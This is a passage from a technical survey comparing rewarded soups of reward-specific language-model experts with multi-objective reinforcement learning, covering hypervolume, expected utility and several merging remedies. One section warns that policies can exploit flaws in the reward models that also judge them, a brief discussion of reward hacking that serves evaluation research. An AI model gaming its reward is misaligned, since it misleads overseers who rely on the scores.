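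Moving the reference point can change which front covers more. From the origin, the equal soup alone covers 0.42 and the two experts without it cover 0.39. From (−0.5, −0.5), the soup covers 1.32 and the experts 1.54, because a more distant reference point gives more weight to extreme scores. *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) gives a similar case, in which one set leads 44 to 40 from one reference point and trails 48 to 49 from another.

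Hypervolume also depends on the units of the scores. Karouzos and Aletras convert each helpfulness and harmlessness score $s$ to $(s+9)/18$ and measure from the origin, so their reference point is a raw score of −9 on both. One of their starting models, Qwen3.5-9B, has a hypervolume of 0.685 before any training, and the soups made from it reach 0.743. Most of that area lies below every model in the comparison, so a seemingly small difference in hypervolume can be a large share of the improvement from training.

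The number of settings should also be the same for each method. An extra point can raise the hypervolume but never lower it, and a soup can supply extra points without further training. Eleven soups therefore have an advantage over five separately trained policies. That advantage is fair when comparing what each method can offer a customer, but it doesn't show that soups are better on average than separately trained policies.

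#### Two conventions

Rame and colleagues use "hypervolume" for the area between the front and an optimal point, so lower is better. In the example, if the optimal point is (1, 1) and the area is the part of the unit square that the front leaves uncovered, three points score 0.45 and four score 0.40. Most later papers use the opposite convention, in which higher is better, including Karouzos and Aletras and *BEAVER* (2025), a benchmark for multi-objective reinforcement learning. A reader who confuses the two conventions would mistake the better result for the worse one.

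#### What the average customer gains

Hayes and colleagues point out that an area has no direct meaning for a customer. One new point at the far end of the range can increase it a lot even if nobody wants that point. Hypervolume can also increase with points that would not be the best choice under any weighted sum. For instance, a soup at (0.4, 0.75) would add 0.01 to the area in the example, although it lies below the line between two of its neighbours.

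They prefer *expected utility*, which is the average score across all possible customers when each gets the policy that suits them best. If every weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness is equally likely, the first three points give an average weighted score of 0.748, and the fourth raises it to 0.755. The fourth point therefore increases hypervolume by 9% but the average customer's score by about 1%, and the customer who benefits most gains 0.05. Expected utility can also rise more than hypervolume. When Hayes and colleagues trained policies to control a dam, expected utility almost doubled at one step while hypervolume rose by only 30%.

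Expected utility needs no reference point, as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but it does need an assumption about what customers want. The paper also uses a stricter version, which scores the policy that the method supplies for each weighting, even if another policy in the set would be better. For soups that set λ equal to μ, the difference between the two versions is the expected utility lost by doing so instead of choosing the best policy in the set.

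A developer who wants to know whether soups can replace a given set of MORL policies can use the *additive ε-indicator*. This is the smallest amount that would have to be added to all the soups' scores so that, for each MORL policy, some soup does at least as well on every reward. If the soups were the first three points and MORL also reached (0.8, 0.55), ε would be 0.2, because the equal soup scores that much lower on helpfulness. The indicator needs no reference point either. But Li and Yao point out that it depends on one worst case, so two sets can get the same value even if one covers the front much better.

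### Whether changing λ gives a real choice

A single good model can have a large hypervolume and offer no choice at all. Karouzos and Aletras therefore report three more measures:

- The *span* of a reward is the difference between its highest and lowest average score across the settings. A small span means that changing λ has little effect on that reward.
- The *number of non-dominated settings* counts the distinct score pairs that no other setting of the same method beats. The other settings are ones that no customer should want.
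- A *reversal* is a fall in a reward's average score when its share goes up by one step. Reversals make the control unpredictable.

The results for ordinary soups of a helpfulness expert and a harmlessness expert show why the extra measures are needed. Higher hypervolume is better, and all four models answered the same test prompts.

| Starting model | Hypervolume of the start | Hypervolume of the soups | Span, helpfulness | Span, harmlessness | Non-dominated settings (of 11) | Reversals, helpfulness / harmlessness |
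|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.367 | 0.624 | 2.95 | 3.84 | 11 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.620 | 0.737 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 4 | 3 / 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.685 | 0.743 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 6 | 3 / 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.697 | 0.748 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 4 | 2 / 4 |

The Olmo soups have the lowest hypervolume, mostly because the starting model was weaker. But they are the only soups in which every setting is a distinct compromise and each step moves both scores in the expected direction. On Qwen3-4B, harmlessness fell at five of the ten steps that should have raised it.

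Some of those reversals may be noise. Karouzos and Aletras generated one response to each of 1,354 prompts and counted any fall larger than a millionth as a reversal. On Qwen3-4B, harmlessness scores span 0.16 in total, so the average step would be about 0.016 even if they rose steadily. Whether or not the reversals are real, a customer who moves the control on this model gets almost the same harmlessness throughout.

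A wide span also doesn't guarantee a useful range of trade-offs. Karouzos and Aletras tested *task arithmetic*, which adds each expert's changes to the starting model in amounts that need not sum to 1. On Qwen3-4B, the 25 combinations they tried had a higher hypervolume (0.765) and far wider spans (1.99 for helpfulness and 0.98 for harmlessness) than the soups. The spans were wide partly because the combinations included the untrained starting model, and one combination was at least as good as all the others on both rewards. This is an excellent result for a developer who wants one good model, but it leaves a developer who wants to serve both the pharmacist and the school with no trade-off to adjust.

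None of the three measures is enough alone, since eleven almost identical soups could all be non-dominated and perfectly ordered. *Sparsity*, another common measure, has the same weakness. It is the sum of the squared gaps between neighbouring scores, divided by the number of gaps along the front. Lower is better, so a cluster of almost identical soups gets an excellent value. Sparsity is also less informative for soups than for separately trained policies, because a developer can fill a gap between two soups by trying a λ between theirs.

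### The fronts from 2023

Rame and colleagues compared soups with scalarised MORL on language tasks, image tasks and the simulated humanoid. The areas in the table follow their convention, so lower is better.

| Task | Rewards | MORL policies | Result for the soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | Several weightings | Slightly worse, 0.367 against 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | Several weightings | Slightly better, 1.176 against 1.186 |
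| Technical answers, film reviews, assistant | Two models of adequacy | Equal weights only | About equal |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | Several weightings | Equal, 0.140 for both |
| Image generation | Two models of visual appeal | Several weightings | Better |
| Finding objects in images | Accuracy on small, medium and large objects | Equal weights | About equal |
| Questions about images | BLEU1, METEOR | No figures given | Described as Pareto-optimal |

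In the news test, the soups left 8% more area uncovered than MORL. The difference of 0.027 is about 3% of the area of the plot in Rame and colleagues' conference slides, where completeness runs from about 1.0 to 1.8 and faithfulness from about −1.8 to −0.8. On Reddit posts, the soups were ahead by less than 1%. The much larger uncovered areas for Reddit don't mean that those soups were worse than the news soups, because the rewards have no natural scale and the researchers don't say where they put the optimal point.

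Neither difference comes with an estimate of chance variation. For captions, Rame and colleagues had two experts per reward, and the fronts shifted somewhat from run to run, though the soups satisfied the inequality every time. With so little repetition, the summaries are best read as showing that soups and MORL performed about equally well.

The image-generation result is the clearest win for soups, but it involved two similar rewards, and adding a conflicting one put MORL ahead.

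For finding objects, an answer counted as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was more than half of the total area they covered. The equal soup tied with the MORL policy, but neither did better than the starting model. Soups of experts trained with reinforcement learning were still clearly better than soups of experts trained for each object size by ordinary supervised learning.

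The question-answering test compared short answers about pictures with ten human answers each. The rewards were BLEU1 and METEOR, averaged over the ten, which give partial credit when an answer shares some words with a human one. Soups of the two experts again formed a front that looked good. A full comparison with MORL would have been especially useful here, because soups had done worse than MORL on the same two scores for captions.

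#### Four and five experts

With more than two rewards, Rame and colleagues mostly tested equal averages. For the assistant, they averaged four experts, each trained on a different reward model of adequacy, and plotted the result on a radar chart with one axis per reward. For captioning, they averaged five experts. This soup beat the starting network on BLEU1, BLEU4, ROUGE and METEOR, and did slightly worse only on CIDEr, which the starting network had already been trained on. When they built captioning soups from one expert up to five, each added expert extended the range of scores on which the soup did well.

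These results show that four or five experts can be averaged into a model that still works. They provide little evidence about the range of trade-offs, because an equal average is a single setting of λ. The area on a radar chart is also a poor substitute for hypervolume, since it depends on the order of the axes.

### When the training rewards are also the judges

All these plots have the training rewards on their axes. If a policy learns to exploit a flaw in a reward model, its point moves up as it would if the answers had improved. New test prompts don't solve this, because the same flawed reward model scores the answers. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may lack robustness and that models can exploit them.

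The problem also affects the comparison with MORL. Averaging dilutes each expert's changes, so a soup might exploit a flaw in the reward less than a policy trained directly on the weighted sum, and therefore score lower despite being the better model. Rame and colleagues suggest that soups could soften the effect of badly designed rewards, but scores from those same rewards can't show whether they do.

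Karouzos and Aletras give a clear example of the risk. In one of their tasks, a model rewrites online comments to remove clues about the author, such as age or occupation, while keeping the wording. A language model, Qwen3-8B, judges whether the clues are gone in both training and the final test. A person or a stronger model might still identify the author from a rewrite that Qwen3-8B passes, and Karouzos and Aletras state that the scores don't establish real protection. A better test would use a judge that wasn't used to train any of the experts, and would have people read a sample of the outputs.

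Results on a single prompt can also differ from the average. Karouzos and Aletras asked a model trained with their method about manipulative marketing techniques. Its harmlessness score was 10.6 with full weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with full weight on helpfulness. Averaged over all test prompts, the same model had no harmlessness reversals.

#### Checking the text itself

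Rame and colleagues did make some checks that don't depend on the training rewards. They measured the perplexity of the news summaries with GPT-2 and with a model that predicts masked words, and they scored the summaries with a news-quality classifier. The classifier's scores also moved between the experts' values as λ changed. For generated images, they used one measure of realism and another of how well the picture fits its prompt, and again found that the mixtures stayed coherent.

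This rules out the most obvious failure, in which averaging two good models produces gibberish. It doesn't test accuracy, because a fluent false sentence can have low perplexity.

With a 20% share for the faithfulness expert, the example summary of a story about vampire hunters in Malawi said that mobs had killed nine people since mid-September, then broke off in the middle of "no-go". With an 80% share, it read, "Malawi vigilante mobs have arrested suspected vampires, resulting in deaths and violence." That sentence is complete but omits the number of deaths, the dates and the reaction of the United Nations. Of the eleven summaries, five of the six with a faithfulness share of 50% or less hit the length limit, and none of the others did. In this example at least, the summaries became more faithful partly because they included fewer claims. A customer who wanted accurate and detailed summaries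 would not learn that from the faithfulness score.

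## Improving a soup whose middle is weak

Sometimes both experts score well but the soups between them are weak. An equal mix may score only 0.66 and 0.62 on the two rewards, for example, when a policy trained on both would reach 0.75 on each. The soups' scores may also bunch together, as they did for Karouzos and Aletras on Qwen3-4B, where only four of the eleven settings were worth offering.

Before trying to fix a weak middle, a developer can train one MORL policy on the equally weighted rewards to find out whether a better middle exists. In the test on finding objects of different sizes, such a policy did no better than the equal soup, so there was no sign that a better way of averaging would have helped. This check takes about as much training as another expert, so a developer may first want to try fixes that need none.

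### Scaling the layers

Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, change how far each layer moves from the starting model. If a network has $L$ layers, the weights of layer $\ell$ become

$$\theta^{(\ell)}=\theta_0^{(\ell)}+s_\ell\sum_i\lambda_i\big(\theta_i^{(\ell)}-\theta_0^{(\ell)}\big),\qquad s_\ell=s_1+(s_L-s_1)\frac{\ell-1}{L-1}.$$

The multiplier $s_\ell$ rises in equal steps from the first layer to the last. At each layer it is the same for every expert, so scaling the experts' changes before averaging them gives the same model as scaling their average afterward.

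The idea comes from work on forgetting. Early layers tend to hold general features that many tasks share, and later layers hold more specialised ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image-classification tasks. Average accuracy rose from 48.3% to 90.5% on the task each model was trained on, but fell from 48.3% to 38.0% on the other seven. Shrinking the changes that fine-tuning made to the early layers brought accuracy on the other tasks back to 48.0% and left accuracy on the model's own task at 90.3%. Shrinking the changes to the later layers instead lowered accuracy on the model's own task much more.

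They then tried the method on a rewarded soup of two LoRA experts, both trained from LLaMA-2 7B to summarise Reddit posts. One was trained on a reward model of human preferences and the other on a reward model of faithfulness to the post. On 1,000 test posts, the scaled soups beat the ordinary ones across the whole range of λ.

In this test, though, the multiplier rose from 1 to 2, so no layer's change shrank and layers moved 1.5 times as far on average as before. Wang and colleagues chose these values without tuning, to save computation, and did not compare them with a soup that multiplied every layer by 1.5. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from making the changes larger, regardless of which layers were changed most. Averaging makes changes smaller. If two experts' changes are equally large and point in unrelated directions, their equal average is only 0.71 times as large as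 either, and this shrinkage alone could make the middle of a soup weak.

Other experiments suggest that the multiplier's size and the layer's depth both matter. When Wang and colleagues averaged 70 CLIP models trained on the same task, accuracy was 79.99%. The best uniform multiplier raised it to 80.17%, and the best depth-dependent one raised it to 80.47%. Depth mattered more when they merged models trained on eight different tasks: accuracy was 69.7% with the best uniform multiplier and 74.2% with multipliers that rose with depth. But in T5, a language model with separate parts for reading and writing text, scaling down the early layers worked only in the part that writes.

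To use this method, a developer needs only the starting weights and some validation prompts for choosing the multipliers. But a large enough multiplier moves the model further from the starting weights than either expert moved, and the KL penalty no longer limits that movement as it did during training. The developer should therefore score the scaled soups with a judge that was not used to train the experts.

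Scaling also leaves each expert's share the same in every layer, so it can't remove the loss caused by using a single coefficient. Kong and colleagues' method avoids this by varying the shares by layer and prompt, but it has to keep every expert loaded.

### Giving each parameter its own coefficient

*Fisher-weighted averaging*, which Matena and Raffel introduced in 2022, goes further and gives every parameter its own shares:

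$$\theta^j=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_iF_i^j\,\theta_i^j}{\sum_i\lambda_iF_i^j}.$$

$F_i^j$ is the *Fisher information* of parameter $j$ in expert $i$. Its estimate is the squared slope of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to that parameter, averaged over many outputs. A parameter that strongly affects an expert's outputs then stays close to that expert's value.

The formula has the same form as the one for the ideal shares in the quadratic theory, with Fisher information in place of curvature. If Fisher information were proportional to curvature, the method would reach the true optimum. In the two-parameter example with a curvature ratio of 10, it would raise an equal soup's score on each reward from 0.75 to 0.917. It would also keep λ adjustable after training. Rame and colleagues call the combination with rewarded soups promising, but say the main obstacle is computing Fisher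 matrices for billions of parameters.

The complete matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a 7-billion-parameter model it has about 49 billion billion entries. The formula above keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per parameter. That still means storing as many extra numbers for each expert as the expert has parameters, and estimating them requires a separate gradient for each of many outputs.

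LoRA makes the Fisher estimate smaller but complicates the averaging. Weighting the individual entries of $A$ and $B$ would average the two factors separately, which can cause cancellations and cross terms. Weighting the entries of the product $BA$ avoids these, but each expert then needs a Fisher value for every entry of the full matrix, even though training adjusted only the two thin factors.

Fisher information may also be a poor guide to the reward. For example, if changing a weight makes the model write "do not" instead of "don't", the output probabilities change a lot, so the Fisher information is high, but the reward for helpfulness hardly changes. Before estimating Fisher information over the whole network, a developer could try it on a small model and check whether the middle improves.

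### Adding a policy between the experts

If the middle is weak because the experts are too far apart, a developer can train another policy on both rewards and mix each expert with it. Rame and colleagues improved on their captioning soups this way. They mixed the BLEU1 and ROUGE experts each with a policy trained on both scores, rather than with each other.

The two-parameter example shows how much this could help in principle. The table gives the weighted reward for a curvature ratio of 10, assuming perfect training and the best λ for each weighting.

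| Weight on the second reward | Soup of the two experts | Soup with the middle policy | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.924 | 0.926 |

The middle policy is optimal for equal weights because it trained on them. The second row's result is more useful because the mixture comes within 0.002 of the optimum for a weighting that no policy trained on.

The gain may be smaller in a real network, and Rame and colleagues tested the method on only one pair of rewards. The added policy must be trained on both rewards. When they mixed the experts with the starting model instead, the mixtures covered only a small part of the front.

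With two rewards, the remedy takes three training runs instead of two. It suits a developer who has already trained the equal-weight policy to check the soup, since they need no further training. With more rewards there are more gaps to fill, and a single equal-weight policy may not help a customer who cares about only two of five rewards. Rame and colleagues suggest training a few policies at different weightings, if the budget allows, and interpolating among them.

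For rewards that conflict strongly, *Rewarded soups* proposes training one joint policy on all the rewards, then training each expert from that policy and averaging the experts as usual. The paper suggests this after MORL beat the soup on two measures of visual appeal and a safety detector, but does not test it. It takes the same number of runs as adding a middle policy, but the experts can't begin training until the joint policy has finished.

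### Training on mixtures of rewards

*Bone Soups* (ACL 2025) replaces the single-reward experts with models trained on mixtures of the rewards. With two rewards, it trains one model on $b\,r_1+(1-b)\,r_2$ and the other on $(1-b)\,r_1+b\,r_2$, where $b$ is between 0.5 and 1. Each of these *ingredients* is trained mostly on one reward but partly on the other, so the two should end up closer together than single-reward experts would.

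Because the ingredients have mixed rewards, setting λ equal to μ no longer makes sense. A customer who wants only the first reward would get a model that gave the second reward a weight of $1-b$. The method instead chooses λ so that the ingredients' reward weights, averaged in the proportions λ, equal the request:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\mu_1\\ \mu_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}b&1-b\\ 1-b&b\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\lambda_1\\ \lambda_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

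Since $\lambda_2=1-\lambda_1$, the first row gives $\mu_1=(1-b)+(2b-1)\lambda_1$, and therefore

$$\lambda_1=\frac{\mu_1-(1-b)}{2b-1}.$$

Suppose the first reward is helpfulness, the second is harmlessness and $b=0.6$. For a customer who weights the rewards 0.55 and 0.45, $\lambda_1=(0.55-0.4)/0.2=0.75$, so the soup is three parts of the first ingredient to one part of the second. The table shows other requests.

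| Requested weighting μ | λ if b = 0.6 | λ if b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (3, −2) | (1.33, −0.33) |

Any requested weighting outside the range between the ingredients' weightings needs a negative coefficient. With $b=0.6$, that is eight of the eleven settings in steps of 0.1. The soup then lies outside the line segment between the ingredients, where linear mode connectivity guarantees nothing. It may also fall below a minimum standard of harmlessness that both ingredients meet. Negative coefficients also amplify random training errors. If the ingredients' errors are independent and have equal variance, the soup with coefficients 3 and −2 has 13 times the error variance of one ingredient, while an equal mix has half.

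#### A small example

The paper illustrates the idea with a model that has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The single-reward experts sit at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. With $b=0.6$, the ingredients sit at about $(1.8,-0.45)$ and $(2.2,-0.71)$, much closer together. These are the scores for a customer who weights the rewards equally:

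| Model | Position | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal soup of the experts | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
| Best soup of the experts | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Equal soup of the ingredients | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |
| True optimum | (2, −0.60) | −2.60 |

The ingredients' soup is almost perfect. But most of the original shortfall comes from setting λ equal to μ. Choosing λ by the soups' scores instead would recover about 70% of that shortfall with no new training.

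In this example, improving the middle of the range makes the results worse for customers with extreme preferences. For a customer who cares only about $r_1$, the conversion gives $(1,0.06)$, which scores −0.87, while the first expert scores a perfect 0.

#### Results against plain soups

The researchers tested the method on long answers to questions with T5-large, and on assistant replies and Reddit summaries with LLaMA-2 7B. They compared eleven settings for each pair of rewards. Higher hypervolume is better, but the numbers can be compared only within a row.

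| Rewards | Model | Plain soups | Bone soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, relevance | T5-large | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Completeness, relevance | T5-large | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factuality, completeness | T5-large | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | LLaMA-2 7B | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness, humour | LLaMA-2 7B | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness, human preference | LLaMA-2 7B | 0.61 | 1.12 |

Bone soups did better in every row, and on the question-answering tasks they also did better with three random seeds. They made the control more reliable for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both rewards were in the order the customer would expect for 84% of pairs of settings with plain soups and for all pairs with bone soups. On factuality and completeness, though, the share fell from 98% to 93%.

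A better middle may not fully explain these gains. The bone soups often beat the single-reward experts at the ends of the range too, whereas in the small example they do worse there. In the training logs, when factuality was the only reward, the model's outputs moved away from the starting model's so quickly that a safety limit stopped training early. With the mixed reward, training stayed stable and produced a model with higher factuality, even though factuality had less weight in the reward. Part of the advantage may therefore come from steadier training, and a developer whose experts already train well could gain less.

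The method also ends by moving the finished soup 10% to 50% further from the starting model. This step improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the comparison did not apply it to the plain soups. As with *LiNeS*, a fair test would apply the same scaling to both. The evaluation used reward models and, for one pair of rewards, GPT-4, but no human judges.

The conversion matters. Soups made from the new ingredients but with λ set equal to μ did worse than plain soups on factuality and completeness, and only slightly better on the other two question-answering pairs. Setting λ equal to μ limited these soups to the short stretch between the ingredients. The exact mixture of rewards mattered less, since soups made with eight other sets of reward weights, chosen without the paper's rule, also beat plain soups.

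#### Choosing b and paying for it

To choose $b$, the researchers trained ingredients with values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual number of steps, and kept the value that gave the highest hypervolume. These trials add 60% to the training steps, or 40% if the developer continues the chosen runs instead of restarting them. A developer who skips these trials and picks 0.7 needs no more runs than for a plain soup, but must score the outputs of each run with every reward.

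Skipping the trials looks reasonable. They selected 0.6 for all three question-answering pairs, but after full training 0.6 was best for only one. The better value was 0.7 for completeness and relevance, and 0.8 for factuality and completeness. The differences were at most 0.03, and all three values beat plain soups on every pair.

### Averaging during training

The remedies so far leave the ingredients to train apart until the end. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, average them repeatedly instead. Their method, Iterative Rewarded Soups, works as follows:

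1. Start one copy of the model for each reward.
2. Train each copy on its own reward for $m$ steps.
3. Average the copies' weights.
4. Restart every copy from the average, and repeat until each has trained for $T$ steps.

The number $m$ controls how far the copies can drift apart. Suppose $m=1$ and the current average is $\rho$. Let $\mathcal L_i$ be the loss for reward $i$, meaning the reward with its sign reversed, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. After one step, copy $i$ has weights $\rho-\eta\nabla\mathcal L_i(\rho)$. Averaging the copies with the requested weights gives

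$$\sum_i\mu_i\big(\rho-\eta\nabla\mathcal L_i(\rho)\big)=\rho-\eta\,\nabla\Big(\sum_i\mu_i\mathcal L_i\Big)(\rho),$$

because the $\mu_i$ sum to 1. This is exactly one training step on the combined loss, so $m=1$ is the same as scalarised MORL. If $m=T$, the copies meet only once, at the end, and the result is an ordinary rewarded soup with λ = μ.

The equality at $m=1$ holds for plain gradient descent. Ghari and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales each copy's gradients separately, so the match is only approximate.

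#### What m does in the quadratic model

The two-parameter example with a curvature ratio of 10 shows what happens between these extremes. Assume that each training step closes 10% of the distance to an expert's value in its steep direction and 1% in its flat direction, and that training and averaging repeat until the average stops changing. With equal weights, the final model scores the same on both rewards:

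| Steps between averages (m) | Score on each reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 0.916 |
| 100 | 0.829 |
| 1,000 | 0.750 |

When the copies train for only a few steps between averages, each moves mainly in the directions that matter most to its reward, and the average ends up near the true optimum. With 1,000 steps between averages, each copy reaches its own optimum in every direction, so restarting makes no difference and the average is the ordinary soup again. So the method should help only if the developer averages well before the copies finish learning their own rewards.

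#### The convergence bound

Ghari and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the final model's combined loss can be above the minimum. They assume that every loss is smooth and strongly convex and that no gradient exceeds a fixed size. Strong convexity of the losses corresponds to the strong concavity that Nie and colleagues assume for rewards. For a fixed $m$, the bound falls roughly in proportion to $1/T$. It is higher if the starting model is far from the optimum or if the rewards disagree, and it has a term that grows with $(m-1)^2$. For an ordinary soup, $m$ grows with $T$, so the bound does not shrink with longer training.

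Ghari and colleagues acknowledge that the losses of real networks may not be convex. Their assumptions also can't all hold over the whole space of weights, because the gradient of a strongly convex function grows without limit. Under these assumptions, the bound is lowest at $m=1$. A larger $m$ can reduce one term of the bound, but the $(m-1)^2$ term more than cancels that reduction. They argue that a moderate $m$ may give the best balance, but the evidence for this has to come from experiments.

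#### Molecules, DNA and summaries

Each test used PPO with three equally weighted rewards. The rewards for molecules were based on three physical properties, and those for DNA were based on a sequence's activity in three types of human cell. Both of these tasks started from small GPT-2 models. The Reddit summary task used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and three reward models scored the outputs.

| Task | m | T | MORL | Ordinary soup | Iterative soup |
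|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 4 | 100 | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| DNA sequences | 8 | 200 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summaries | 40 | 160 | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

For molecules and DNA, each model generated 10,000 candidates, and the score is the average reward of the best ones, meaning those that no other candidate from the same model dominated. This makes sense for drug design, where a chemist needs a few excellent molecules, but it is a poor measure of a typical output. For summaries, the score averages all the outputs and includes ROUGE along with the three rewards.

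The iterative soup had the highest average reward in each task, beating the ordinary soup by 7% for molecules, 5% for DNA and 2% for summaries. Its summaries scored higher on all three rewards. For molecules, the ordinary soup was slightly better on one of the three properties, and its outputs were more evenly balanced across them.

The study reports no repeated runs, and the DNA advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced PPO with RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. MORL then scored 0.579, the ordinary soup 0.581 and the iterative soup 0.583. In the summary comparison, the researchers tried seven sets of mixing coefficients at each of the iterative soup's merges during training and kept the best, but they made this choice only once for the ordinary soup. A similar search on DNA did not help, so the extra choices may have had little effect. The study reports only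 one $m$ for each task, so it doesn't show how sensitive the results are to that value.

A better merging method can recover some of the same gain. When Ghari and colleagues combined the ordinary molecule experts with MolMoE, a merging method designed for molecules, the average reward rose from 1.306 to 1.340, closing about a third of the gap to the iterative soup. MolMoE did not raise the iterative soup's average reward, but it did make the outputs more balanced.

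#### What repeated averaging gives up

With three rewards, an iterative soup takes as many training steps as three ordinary experts. Every copy must finish its round before each merge, so separate teams can't train them at their own pace. Ghari and colleagues let the developer train only a random subset of the copies in each round, which takes less compute but loosens the bound.

The larger drawback is that the developer can no longer choose the trade-off freely after training, because every merge needs a weighting and each later step builds on the result. If the developer trains with equal weights and the school then asks for more harmlessness, the copies from the last round leave little room to adjust. In the molecule test, those copies would have trained apart for only four of the 100 steps. To serve both the school and the pharmacist properly, the developer would need two complete runs.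 Karouzos and Aletras keep the choice open by training the adapters jointly under changing weightings.

A developer could also average the copies repeatedly at first, then let them train apart for the rest of the run. Rame and colleagues similarly propose starting the experts from a jointly trained model. Training the copies apart for longer lets the customer adjust more, but makes the middle more likely to become weak again.

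## How the trade-offs compare with multi-objective reinforcement learning

Most remedies for a soup that performs poorly at intermediate weightings add some training on combined rewards. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) trains on combined rewards throughout, so it is the natural standard for judging a soup's trade-offs. One form, scalarised MORL, trains a separate policy for each weighting. The other trains a single *preference-conditioned policy* that takes the requested weighting μ as an input, so one training run has to cover the whole range of weightings.

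A policy trained separately for one weighting of the rewards shows how good that compromise can get with a full training run. A policy conditioned on the weighting is the more direct substitute for a soup, because both can be adjusted to any weighting on request.

### Two ways to condition a policy

The simplest way is to write the weighting into the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". At each training step, the method samples a weighting, adds it to the start of a request, generates an answer and scores it on every reward. The update makes answers with a high weighted score more likely. All weightings share the same parameters, and the model has to learn from the rewards what the numbers mean. It sometimes fails to learn this, because a policy that makes the same sensible compromise at every weighting already gets a fair reward, and training can stop improving at that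 point.

The other way is to let μ change the parameters. A Google team that included Alexandre Rame did this in 2024 with Conditional Language Policy, which keeps a separate copy of some parameters for each reward and averages the copies in the proportions μ, as a soup does. Unlike the models in a soup, the copies are trained together. Each training step draws a weighting, averages the copies in those proportions and trains the result on the rewards with the same weighting. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, report that the rewards could share many of the parameters with little effect on performance, and that also adding the weighting to the prompt could make the model more responsive.

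Some evidence from a related problem suggests that conditioning through parameters gives more reliable control. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models that let users choose how much weight to put on avoiding the worst answers. Changing the parameters controlled this more reliably than stating the level in the prompt.

### Why training on the compromises can help

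Training single-reward experts never involves generating answers from a mixture of their weights, so it doesn't correct mixtures that perform poorly.

The two-parameter example with a curvature ratio of 10 shows how much joint training could gain. Joint training would keep the soup's straight line between two sets of weights, but set its two ends to maximise the weighted reward averaged over all weightings, with λ = μ. This moves the ends from (0, 0) and (1, 1) to about (−0.06, 0.64) and (0.36, 1.06). The table gives the weighted reward for three customers, using the best λ for each customer in the soup of experts.

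| Weight on the second reward | Soup of two experts | Jointly trained line | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.925 | 0.926 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.914 | 0.917 |

Joint training loses 0.04 for customers who want only one reward and gains up to 0.16 for those who want a balance. The result depends on which weightings training covers. If training sampled only the two extremes, the ends of the jointly trained line would return to (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the line would be an ordinary soup.

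### A prompted policy trained on pairs of answers

Gupta and colleagues compared a prompted policy with two kinds of soup. Their method, multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), draws a weighting, generates two answers to the same prompt and computes the weighted score of each. It then applies the DPO loss, treating the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model, on two pairs of rewards: helpfulness and harmlessness for an assistant, and quality and factual consistency for Reddit summaries.

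The researchers compared the conditioned policies with two rewarded soups. They trained the experts in the standard soup with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and those in the other, *ODPO Soups*, with online DPO, each on a single reward. *ODPO Soups* is the fairer comparison because it differs from the conditioned policies only in how it covers the weightings. The conditioned policies trained for two passes through the data and each expert for one, so the total amount of training was the same.

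Across eleven weightings, the MO-ODPO front dominated the standard soup's front on both tasks and with both model sizes. It didn't dominate the ODPO Soups, which had the highest score on each single reward and the widest range. But Gupta and colleagues judged the ODPO Soups' trade-offs inferior, because each expert did poorly on the reward it wasn't trained on. Similarly, in the two-parameter example, separate experts do better at the ends of the front, while joint training does better between them.

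The researchers also had another model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare answers to 1,000 prompts. A method won a prompt if its answer was better on one quality and at least tied on the other, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 points higher than those of the other methods, with the smallest gap against a prompted policy trained with REINFORCE. This suggests that its lead doesn't come only from being judged by the rewards used in training. But the test used only two weightings, 80 to 20 in each direction, so it didn't cover equal weights, where a soup's performance can suffer most.

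### Choosing the weightings to train on

One weakness of a prompted policy, which soups avoid, is that its developer must decide how often each weighting comes up in training. Gupta and colleagues drew weightings from a Dirichlet distribution. A concentration of 1 makes every weighting equally likely, lower values favour single rewards, and higher values favour near-equal weightings. With a low concentration, the assistant could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. For summaries, a high concentration left nearly all the scores clustered around one point. The best values were 1.0 for the assistant and 0.7 for summaries.

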